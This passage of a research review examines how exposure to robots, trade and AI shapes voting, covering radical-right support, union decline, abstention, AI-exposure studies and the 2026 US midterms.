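$\hat{P}_{ij}$ is the predicted probability that the person would have worked in occupation $j$, $\theta_j$ is a score for how open that occupation is to automation, and $\Delta R$ is the recent proportional growth in the country's robots. For example, a hypothetical man with little schooling might have had a 60% chance of an assembly job scored 0.9 and a 40% chance of a job scored 0.2. His vulnerability is the average of the two scores weighted by those chances, or 0.62. A woman with a degree, whose chances of the same jobs were 10% and 90%, has a vulnerability of 0.27. If the country's robots grew by 10%, multiplying each vulnerability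 by 0.1 gives exposures of 0.062 for him and 0.027 for her.

The results depend on the source of the occupation scores. With scores based on experts' judgements and detailed descriptions of tasks, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raises the probability of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points. The effect is 1.3 points with scores from a 1997 survey that asked workers whether new technology would increase or reduce the number of jobs.

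The invented pair also illustrates a possible source of error. The score is built from education and gender, and less-educated men are more likely to vote for the radical right for many reasons. Anelli and colleagues cannot fully control for those traits without removing most of what they want to measure. Instead they control for current occupational class, basic values and attitudes to gay rights, through which education might separately influence the vote. The estimate falls by about a quarter but remains clearly positive. It barely changes when they allow each region its own starting level and trend. These checks make the direction of the effect credible, but education may still account for some of its size.

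The version published two years later, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), is narrower but builds the individual score from the same three components. It covers 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. Anelli and colleagues stress that automation creates winners and losers within the same area, which a purely regional comparison can miss. They find that the link with radical-right voting remains after they control for nativism, fear of losing status, cultural traditionalism and globalization, which earlier researchers had proposed as causes, but that automation also interacts with these factors.

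### Separating robots from trade in Austria

Robots and imports both reduce factory employment, so a study of either may pick up some of the other's effect. Bekhtiar (2025), in *The decline of manufacturing employment and the rise of the far-right*, estimates both effects in Austria, where the Freedom Party was winning large numbers of working-class votes well before most far-right parties elsewhere. He first measures the effect of factory job losses from all causes across 158 commuting zones from 1995 to 2019. A 1% fall in manufacturing employment increased the far right's vote share by about 1.2%, for example from 20% to roughly 20.2% of the vote.

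Between 1995 and 2017 that share grew by 18.7%, again relative to its starting level. Bekhtiar attributes about a third of the growth to the decline of manufacturing and a little over half to immigration. He finds that robots and trade with China and the former Eastern Bloc contributed roughly equally to the manufacturing effect.

The equal split is the weakest part of the study. One standard deviation more robot exposure raised the far-right share by an estimated 1.2%, but with a conventional standard error of 2.0, that estimate is indistinguishable from zero. Bekhtiar also reports an alternative standard error of 0.2, using a method designed for shift-share studies that groups places with similar industries. The method is meant to prevent false confidence, but here it makes the estimate look almost ten times more precise, which is hard to trust when the robot data separate only a few industries.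 The trade estimate is more reliable, and the estimate for manufacturing decline as a whole is more reliable than either.

### Why the losses helped the right

In the 2019 working paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in individual exposure, measured with the expert scores, raised the vote for right-wing parties that oppose open trade and European integration by about 2.3 points. It lowered the vote for the pro-trade left and the pro-trade right by about 1.4 points each. Left-wing parties that opposed open trade made no detectable gain, so protectionism alone was not enough to win these voters. The left failed to gain even though Anelli and colleagues cite two studies in which workers in automatable jobs were more likely to want the government to reduce inequality. González-Rostani (2022), in *Automation, Culture, and Vote Choice*, describes the wider evidence on this preference as mixed.

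Piero Stanig suspected that the decline of trade unions was part of the reason. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, he said his team was collecting union data to test this. Comparable membership figures existed only for whole countries, so the researchers had to construct local ones. They used surveys to estimate how likely people were to belong to a union based on their age, gender, education, job, industry and region. They then used census data to find how many people of each type lived in a region.

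*Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025), which covers 15 countries from 2002 to 2018, finds that a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure reduced the share of workers in unions by 0.344 standard deviations. The share fell because employment moved from heavily unionised industries such as car making to services such as logistics and personal care, where unions have always struggled to recruit. Membership did not clearly fall within the industries that bought robots.

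Unions connected workers to left-wing parties and encouraged them to see politics as a conflict over pay and public spending. Agnolin and colleagues cite research finding that workers outside unions were less likely to vote for parties that would serve their economic interests and more likely to vote on cultural grounds. In the United States, James Feigenbaum and colleagues found that weakening unions lowered turnout and the Democratic vote. The 2025 study shows that robots reduced union membership, but it does not establish how much of the radical right's gain resulted from that decline.

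Voters also had less reason than before to believe that the mainstream left would protect them. According to Anelli and colleagues, social democratic parties moved towards the centre on economics and attracted educated professionals who liked their liberal social values. After the financial crisis, tight budgets made promises of compensation harder to believe. In Austria, factory decline reduced the vote of the Social Democrats, who had governed for much of the period in coalition with the conservatives, more than that of any other party. The tiny Communist Party, which had no such record, also lost a small share of the vote, so exposed voters were not looking for just any alternative.

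Workers who lost factory jobs may have wanted back more than their income. A factory job gave a man without much schooling a respected place in his town, which a welfare payment of the same value does not. Peter Hall and Noam Gidron found that less-educated men in rich countries felt their social standing had slipped between the late 1980s and 2014, and that people who placed themselves low on the social ladder were more likely to support the radical right. Radical right parties promise to restore an older way of life, often one in which men are the breadwinners.

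González-Rostani finds, using surveys from 13 European countries, that nostalgia and hostility to immigrants account for part of the effect of automation on the radical-right vote. The order of events is uncertain, though, because people may first choose a party out of anger about work and adopt its views on immigration later.

### Blaming foreigners for machines

Trump promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs, many of them lost to automation, yet Frey and colleagues note that he barely mentioned technology. Many researchers conclude that voters blame the wrong cause. IFOW's *Automation, digitalisation and artificial intelligence in the workplace*, a summary of a review by Aina Gallego and Thomas Kurer, warns that this leads people to support policies that do not fit the problem. Tariffs, for example, do not help workers whose employers have replaced them with robots.

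Experiments lend the idea some support. Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik found that people respond to job losses by asking for protection from imports even when they know that technology or weak demand caused them. When Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz asked people to choose which workers a company should lay off, they picked more immigrants if the reason was automation than if it was an ordinary restructuring.

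Participants in both experiments had been told the cause, so the results don't quite show ignorance. Workers outside the laboratory often know the cause too. In a 2014 American poll of people aged 25 to 54 who were out of work, 35% said that technology replacing jobs was a reason, slightly more than the 32% who named jobs going overseas. González-Rostani rejects the assumption that exposed voters are confused. She argues that when machines make jobs scarce, people have good reason to worry about who else is competing for those that remain.

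That explains voters' worry better than their choice of remedy. Voters can also choose only among the programmes that politicians offer, and few politicians have campaigned against robots. Even a worker who knew that robots had replaced jobs on the assembly line might have found that the only candidate talking about lost factory jobs blamed China and Mexico.

### Workers who stop voting

Some exposed workers withdraw from politics instead. *Engaged robots, disengaged workers* (González-Rostani, 2024) finds in surveys from several rich democracies that workers exposed to technological change are less likely to feel close to any party. In the Austrian study, Bekhtiar includes non-voters by measuring each party's votes as a share of all eligible adults. For a 10% fall in manufacturing employment, non-voting rose by 1.2 points. The Social Democrats lost about 3.1 points and the conservatives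 0.9, while the far right gained 1.7 and small parties 0.8.

These are net changes, so they don't show which voters switched to which party. Former Social Democrats may have switched to the conservatives while former conservatives switched to the far right. A party's share can also rise without any new supporters if other parties' voters abstain. If 20 of 100 voters back the far right and 10 of the others stay at home next time, its share rises from 20% to 22%. Bekhtiar checks for this by using vote counts instead of shares, and still finds gains for the far right.

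The people who stop voting may be the ones who have already lost the most. IFOW, summarising a 2019 study by Zhen Jie Im and colleagues, reports that the radical right attracted workers who were just about managing and feared a decline, while those in actual hardship were more apathetic. But economic loss does not always lead people to stop voting. In the United States, turnout in House elections rose in the districts most exposed to Chinese imports. The individual estimates by Anelli and colleagues cover only people who named a party they had voted for, so they miss anyone who had given up on voting.

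## What the findings predict for AI

The voters who reacted to imports and robots were concentrated in factory regions, and many of the parties they turned to blamed foreigners. Whether AI has similar effects depends on who loses from it, whether the losses cluster in particular places, how fast they come, whom voters blame and which parties offer a response. So far AI looks different in nearly all of these respects, though not all of the differences suggest a milder reaction.

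### Who is exposed, and where they live

AI exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, or that people already use it for. *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025) lists the most and least exposed occupations on one widely used set of scores. Psychologists, lawyers, actuaries and university teachers are near the top, while roofers and bricklayers are near the bottom. Machine operators, the kind of factory workers robots tend to replace, are also near the bottom.

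High exposure to AI can help or hurt a worker. A lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast may earn more, or her firm may need fewer lawyers. So far the losses seem to fall mainly on people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the largest American payroll company and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% in relative terms, after accounting for how their employers were doing generally. Employment of experienced workers in those occupations held steady.

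Some of the young people who miss out take lower-paid work. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino, 2026) reports that graduates of AI-exposed subjects are ending up in shops and restaurants. Researchers could easily overlook them, because a survey that scored people by their current job would class a computer science graduate who works in a café as safe from AI. Anelli and colleagues described the same problem with the factory worker who became a janitor.

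The places most exposed to AI are different too. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, written for the Brookings Institution, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) measured each US county's exposure by combining data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models with the county's mix of occupations. They gave twice as much weight to tasks that Claude completes with little human input as to tasks that a person and Claude work on together. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, including Manhattan, San Francisco and the counties that contain Seattle and Minneapolis.

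Muro and colleagues say this correlation does not mean that these counties face immediate job losses. Their score measures how much of the local work involves AI, which may destroy jobs, create them or change them. The figure also doesn't show that AI changed any votes. It compares exposure with the result of one election, and counties with many office workers have many graduates, who tend to vote Democratic for other reasons. It also counts everyone's votes together, so it doesn't show how the exposed workers voted.

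The map is more useful as evidence of how evenly AI exposure is spread. Exposure ranges from about 10% in the least exposed states to up to 17% in the most exposed, a much narrower range than for robots, which were concentrated in places that made cars. Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where robots and imports supposedly decided the 2016 election, have only moderate AI exposure. Offices are spread across the country, so there may never be an AI equivalent of the furniture town that lost its main industry. An even spread of losses would also make any political effect harder to detect by comparing places.

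### Slower hiring instead of plant closures

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005–19 had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports this estimate from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the researchers, employers mostly stopped hiring white-collar workers rather than laying them off.

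The white-collar shortfall is about as large as the loss of manufacturing jobs to Chinese competition between 2000 and 2007. But it includes everything that has held employment below its old trend, while the China figure isolates the effect of imports. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Job advertisements offer slightly better evidence of an effect from AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while across the whole economy it barely changed. But some of those industries may also have overhired during the pandemic.

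A backlash is probably harder to organise when firms slow hiring than when they lay people off. When a plant closes, hundreds of people in one town lose their jobs on the same day and know who made the decision. A graduate whose applications go unanswered may not know whether AI, interest rates or her own CV was to blame, and she doesn't know the other rejected applicants. But the European research on robots suggests that people can feel a loss without being laid off.

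### How people in AI-exposed jobs vote

Most early studies of AI exposure do not find the rightward shift that followed the adoption of robots. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) found a leftward shift across 2,715 US counties between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. They measured growth in job advertisements listing AI skills, weighted by each county's earlier mix of occupations. A one-standard-deviation increase, or about 0.1% in the share of vacancies, raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.6.

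The paper offers two explanations. One is that AI hiring improved the local economy, so moderate voters rewarded President Joe Biden's party. The other is that AI hiring attracted graduates, who lean Democratic. If the first is right, the same boom should help Republicans under a Republican president.

An effect of 3.4 points is surprisingly large for such a small change in vacancies. One possible reason is that the study's shift-share measure uses each county's own change in AI vacancies instead of a national one, so anything that helped a county's economy could have raised both its AI hiring and its Democratic vote. Antoniades and colleagues control for many local conditions and report that a test on the 2016–2020 period supports their design, but they do not use an instrument. The study also provides little evidence about displacement, because a county advertising for AI specialists is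 gaining jobs. The researchers expect the pattern to change as AI spreads.

*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Lall 2026) studied Western Europe using observational data and original experiments. Workers in occupations more exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Lall's explanation is that these workers expect AI to raise their pay without putting their jobs at much greater risk, which gives them little reason to want higher taxes or a new political order.

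*How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* reaches the opposite conclusion about the radical right, finding that workers more exposed to AI were more likely to support it. The study uses three waves of the European Social Survey from 26 countries and measures exposure by how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI patents describe. Declining trust in politics and a tendency to blame migration for the effects of technology seemed to explain the link, much as in the research on robots. The interviews took place between 2016 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so the result cannot reflect workers' experience of today's AI.

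The two European studies cover different countries, and their results may also depend on the exposure score used. Inglese used three scores to rate how exposed British students' fields of study were, and followed the students' answers in a survey from 2017 to 2024. As exposure rose, students moved towards redistribution on two of the scores, with no clear change on the third. The largest shift was only about 0.02 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of exposure. Inglese found no move towards Reform UK, the main radical-right party, on any of the scores. Since the redistribution result depended on the score used, the choice of score could easily explain differences between the two European studies as well.

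Party loyalty seems to have little to do with who uses AI. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) analysed a Gallup survey of American workers and found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The gap was no longer statistically significant once they compared people with similar education, and it reversed when they also accounted for occupation and industry. But workers' beliefs about how likely they were to lose their jobs did begin to differ by party. There was no detectable difference through 2025, and a gap of 4.2 points by the first quarter of 2026. Americans may be starting to take their view of AI's dangers from their party, whatever their job.

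### How people who feel threatened react

Studies of perceived threat, a worker's own belief that technology endangers their job, find more discontent than studies of exposure. *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025) uses the OECD's 2022 Risks that Matter survey, with 23,420 people in 27 countries who were working or looking for work. The survey asked how likely it was that a robot, software, an algorithm or AI would replace their job within five years. About a third thought it likely, and graduates were about as worried as everyone else.

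Graduates who felt threatened were around three percentage points more likely to support a populist or radical-right party than graduates who did not. They were also about two points less likely to support the left, but that difference could be due to chance. Among people without degrees, those who felt threatened were not clearly more or less likely to support the populist right, which is surprising given the research on robots. The survey ended just before ChatGPT appeared and did not ask about AI separately. It is also hard to tell whether feeling threatened changed how people voted, since someone who distrusts the whole system may both expect to lose their job and vote for a populist.

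Experiments can address that problem. Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs ran two in Britain and the United States for a 2026 paper in *PNAS*, summarised by the University of Vienna. Some participants read a scenario in which AI replaced human labour, and others read one in which it created jobs. The first group then expressed less trust in democratic institutions and less willingness to engage politically with AI. In surveys of over 37,000 people in 38 European countries, the researchers had already found that people who thought AI destroyed jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less politically active.

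The experiments are good evidence that the message changed people's answers, because the researchers decided who read which scenario. They are weaker evidence about elections. Antoniades and colleagues cite research showing that asking people to imagine losing their jobs can strongly shape what they say, and a change in attitude just after reading a text may fade. The finding on engagement suggests that some worried workers would withdraw from politics, as many Austrians did when factory jobs declined, instead of demanding new laws.

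Money may not be enough to prevent a political backlash against AI. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and asked workers how much guaranteed income they would need to leave their job. Most would leave for their current salary or less, but 20% would stay even if offered 120% of it. Only about a quarter valued their job mainly for the pay. The rest most valued its purpose, companionship or status, and these motives were about as common among white-collar as blue-collar workers. When workers with these motives expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, they became more likely to see the political system as "rigged", and the increase was steeper than among people who worked mainly for money.

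Answers about a hypothetical income are only a rough guide to behaviour, and the link between expected harm and distrust is a correlation. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. Still, the result fits the evidence that factory workers who lost their jobs missed more than their wages. It also gives some support to the position of Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents. Irwin and Brown report that he wants governments to use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services rather than rely on cash payments.

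### Why exposure and fear can point in opposite directions

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because most exposed workers may not feel threatened. Take an invented occupation in which everyone is highly exposed to AI. Thirty per cent fear for their jobs, and this makes them three points more likely to vote for the populist right, as in Knotz's survey. The other 70% expect a pay rise, which makes them two points less likely to do so. The average effect, in percentage points, is:

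$$0.30 \times 3 + 0.70 \times (-2) = -0.5$$

Studies would correctly find both that exposure to AI turns workers away from the populist right and that fear of AI draws them towards it. If the share of workers who fear AI rose above 40%, the average effect would switch from lowering populist-right support to raising it, even if jobs were no more exposed and workers responded to fear as they did before.

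Exposure scores were a better guide to harm with robots than they are with AI, because most people who scored highly were those the machines could replace. With AI, the same score can apply to both a senior lawyer who gets more done and a trainee whom the firm no longer hires. The exposure studies therefore reflect the present, when many exposed workers are still benefiting. The studies of fear are probably a better guide to what would happen if AI displaced experienced workers in large numbers, but people who say they feel threatened may already be more pessimistic than their colleagues, which would bias the results.

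### What the parties are offering

So far, few politicians have proposed compensating workers who lose out to AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) draws on about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg used a language model to find the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work and to classify what the speakers proposed. Support for adoption and investment made up 55.2% of the proposals, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation, such as unemployment benefits or a basic income, 2.3%.

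Radical-right parties sided with the mainstream right. Both described AI as an opportunity in at least about 80% of the speeches that took a clear view. The radical left described it as a threat in about 90% of such speeches and was the only group that mainly favoured regulation. Greens were split between regulation and adoption, while social democrats leaned towards adoption. AI and work still accounted for less than 1% of parliamentary speech in 2026, so these positions could easily change.

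A worker who wants limits on AI would therefore find little support on the radical right in most countries. But the spread of robots won votes for radical-right parties even though they talked about immigration and national decline instead of campaigning against robots. AI could win them votes in the same way, even if they praise it, provided the people who lose from it are open to that message. Young graduates have mostly not been open to it, though Knotz's result suggests that fear could make some of them more receptive.

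The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* against expecting populism from both US parties. Writing soon after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in 2025, he thought Democrats were more likely to campaign against AI over jobs. Their economic populists already attacked large corporations, and the young, urban office workers most at risk were largely Democratic voters. Republicans would struggle to run against AI because they were in power while it spread and had allied themselves with technology companies. They could also claim credit for blue-collar jobs in building AI infrastructure.

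### The 2026 midterms

The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first large test of these ideas. Democrats won both houses by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses from AI, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. Democrats went further in attacking the industry, as Leicht had expected. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for federal office or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024.

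Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies, so it has an interest in making the issue look important. Its account of the advertisements is still useful, because it lists the cost of living and political corruption, rather than jobs, as the most common themes. Voters who are angry about AI have an obvious domestic target, unlike people who lost work to imports or robots, but their complaint is only partly about work.

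AI's effect on the election result is disputed. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Hashim argues that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both claims can be true, because a lifelong Democrat can truthfully call AI a major factor in a vote she would have cast anyway, and some of the 56% may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

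Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, lost their races. But Republicans were losing across the country, so these defeats don't settle the matter. Voters may have punished the party in power, as they may also have done in 2016. If that is the main way economic anger affects votes, AI could help the left in one election and the right in the next.

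Local votes on data centres are much clearer evidence of a backlash. Gage counts 41 such measures in ten states, 40 of which went against the industry. These results also cast doubt on Leicht's idea that Republicans could win support with blue-collar jobs in AI infrastructure, at least in the places that voted. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

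National regulation has become more likely too. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas for companies and federal agencies. Hashim predicts that within months Congress will pass a strong law that sets safety standards and requires testing for the most powerful models, though President Trump would still have to sign it. Such a law would mainly address the risk that AI systems cause serious harm, while limits on data centres mainly address bills and land use. These measures might slow AI down, but they wouldn't directly help graduates find a first job.
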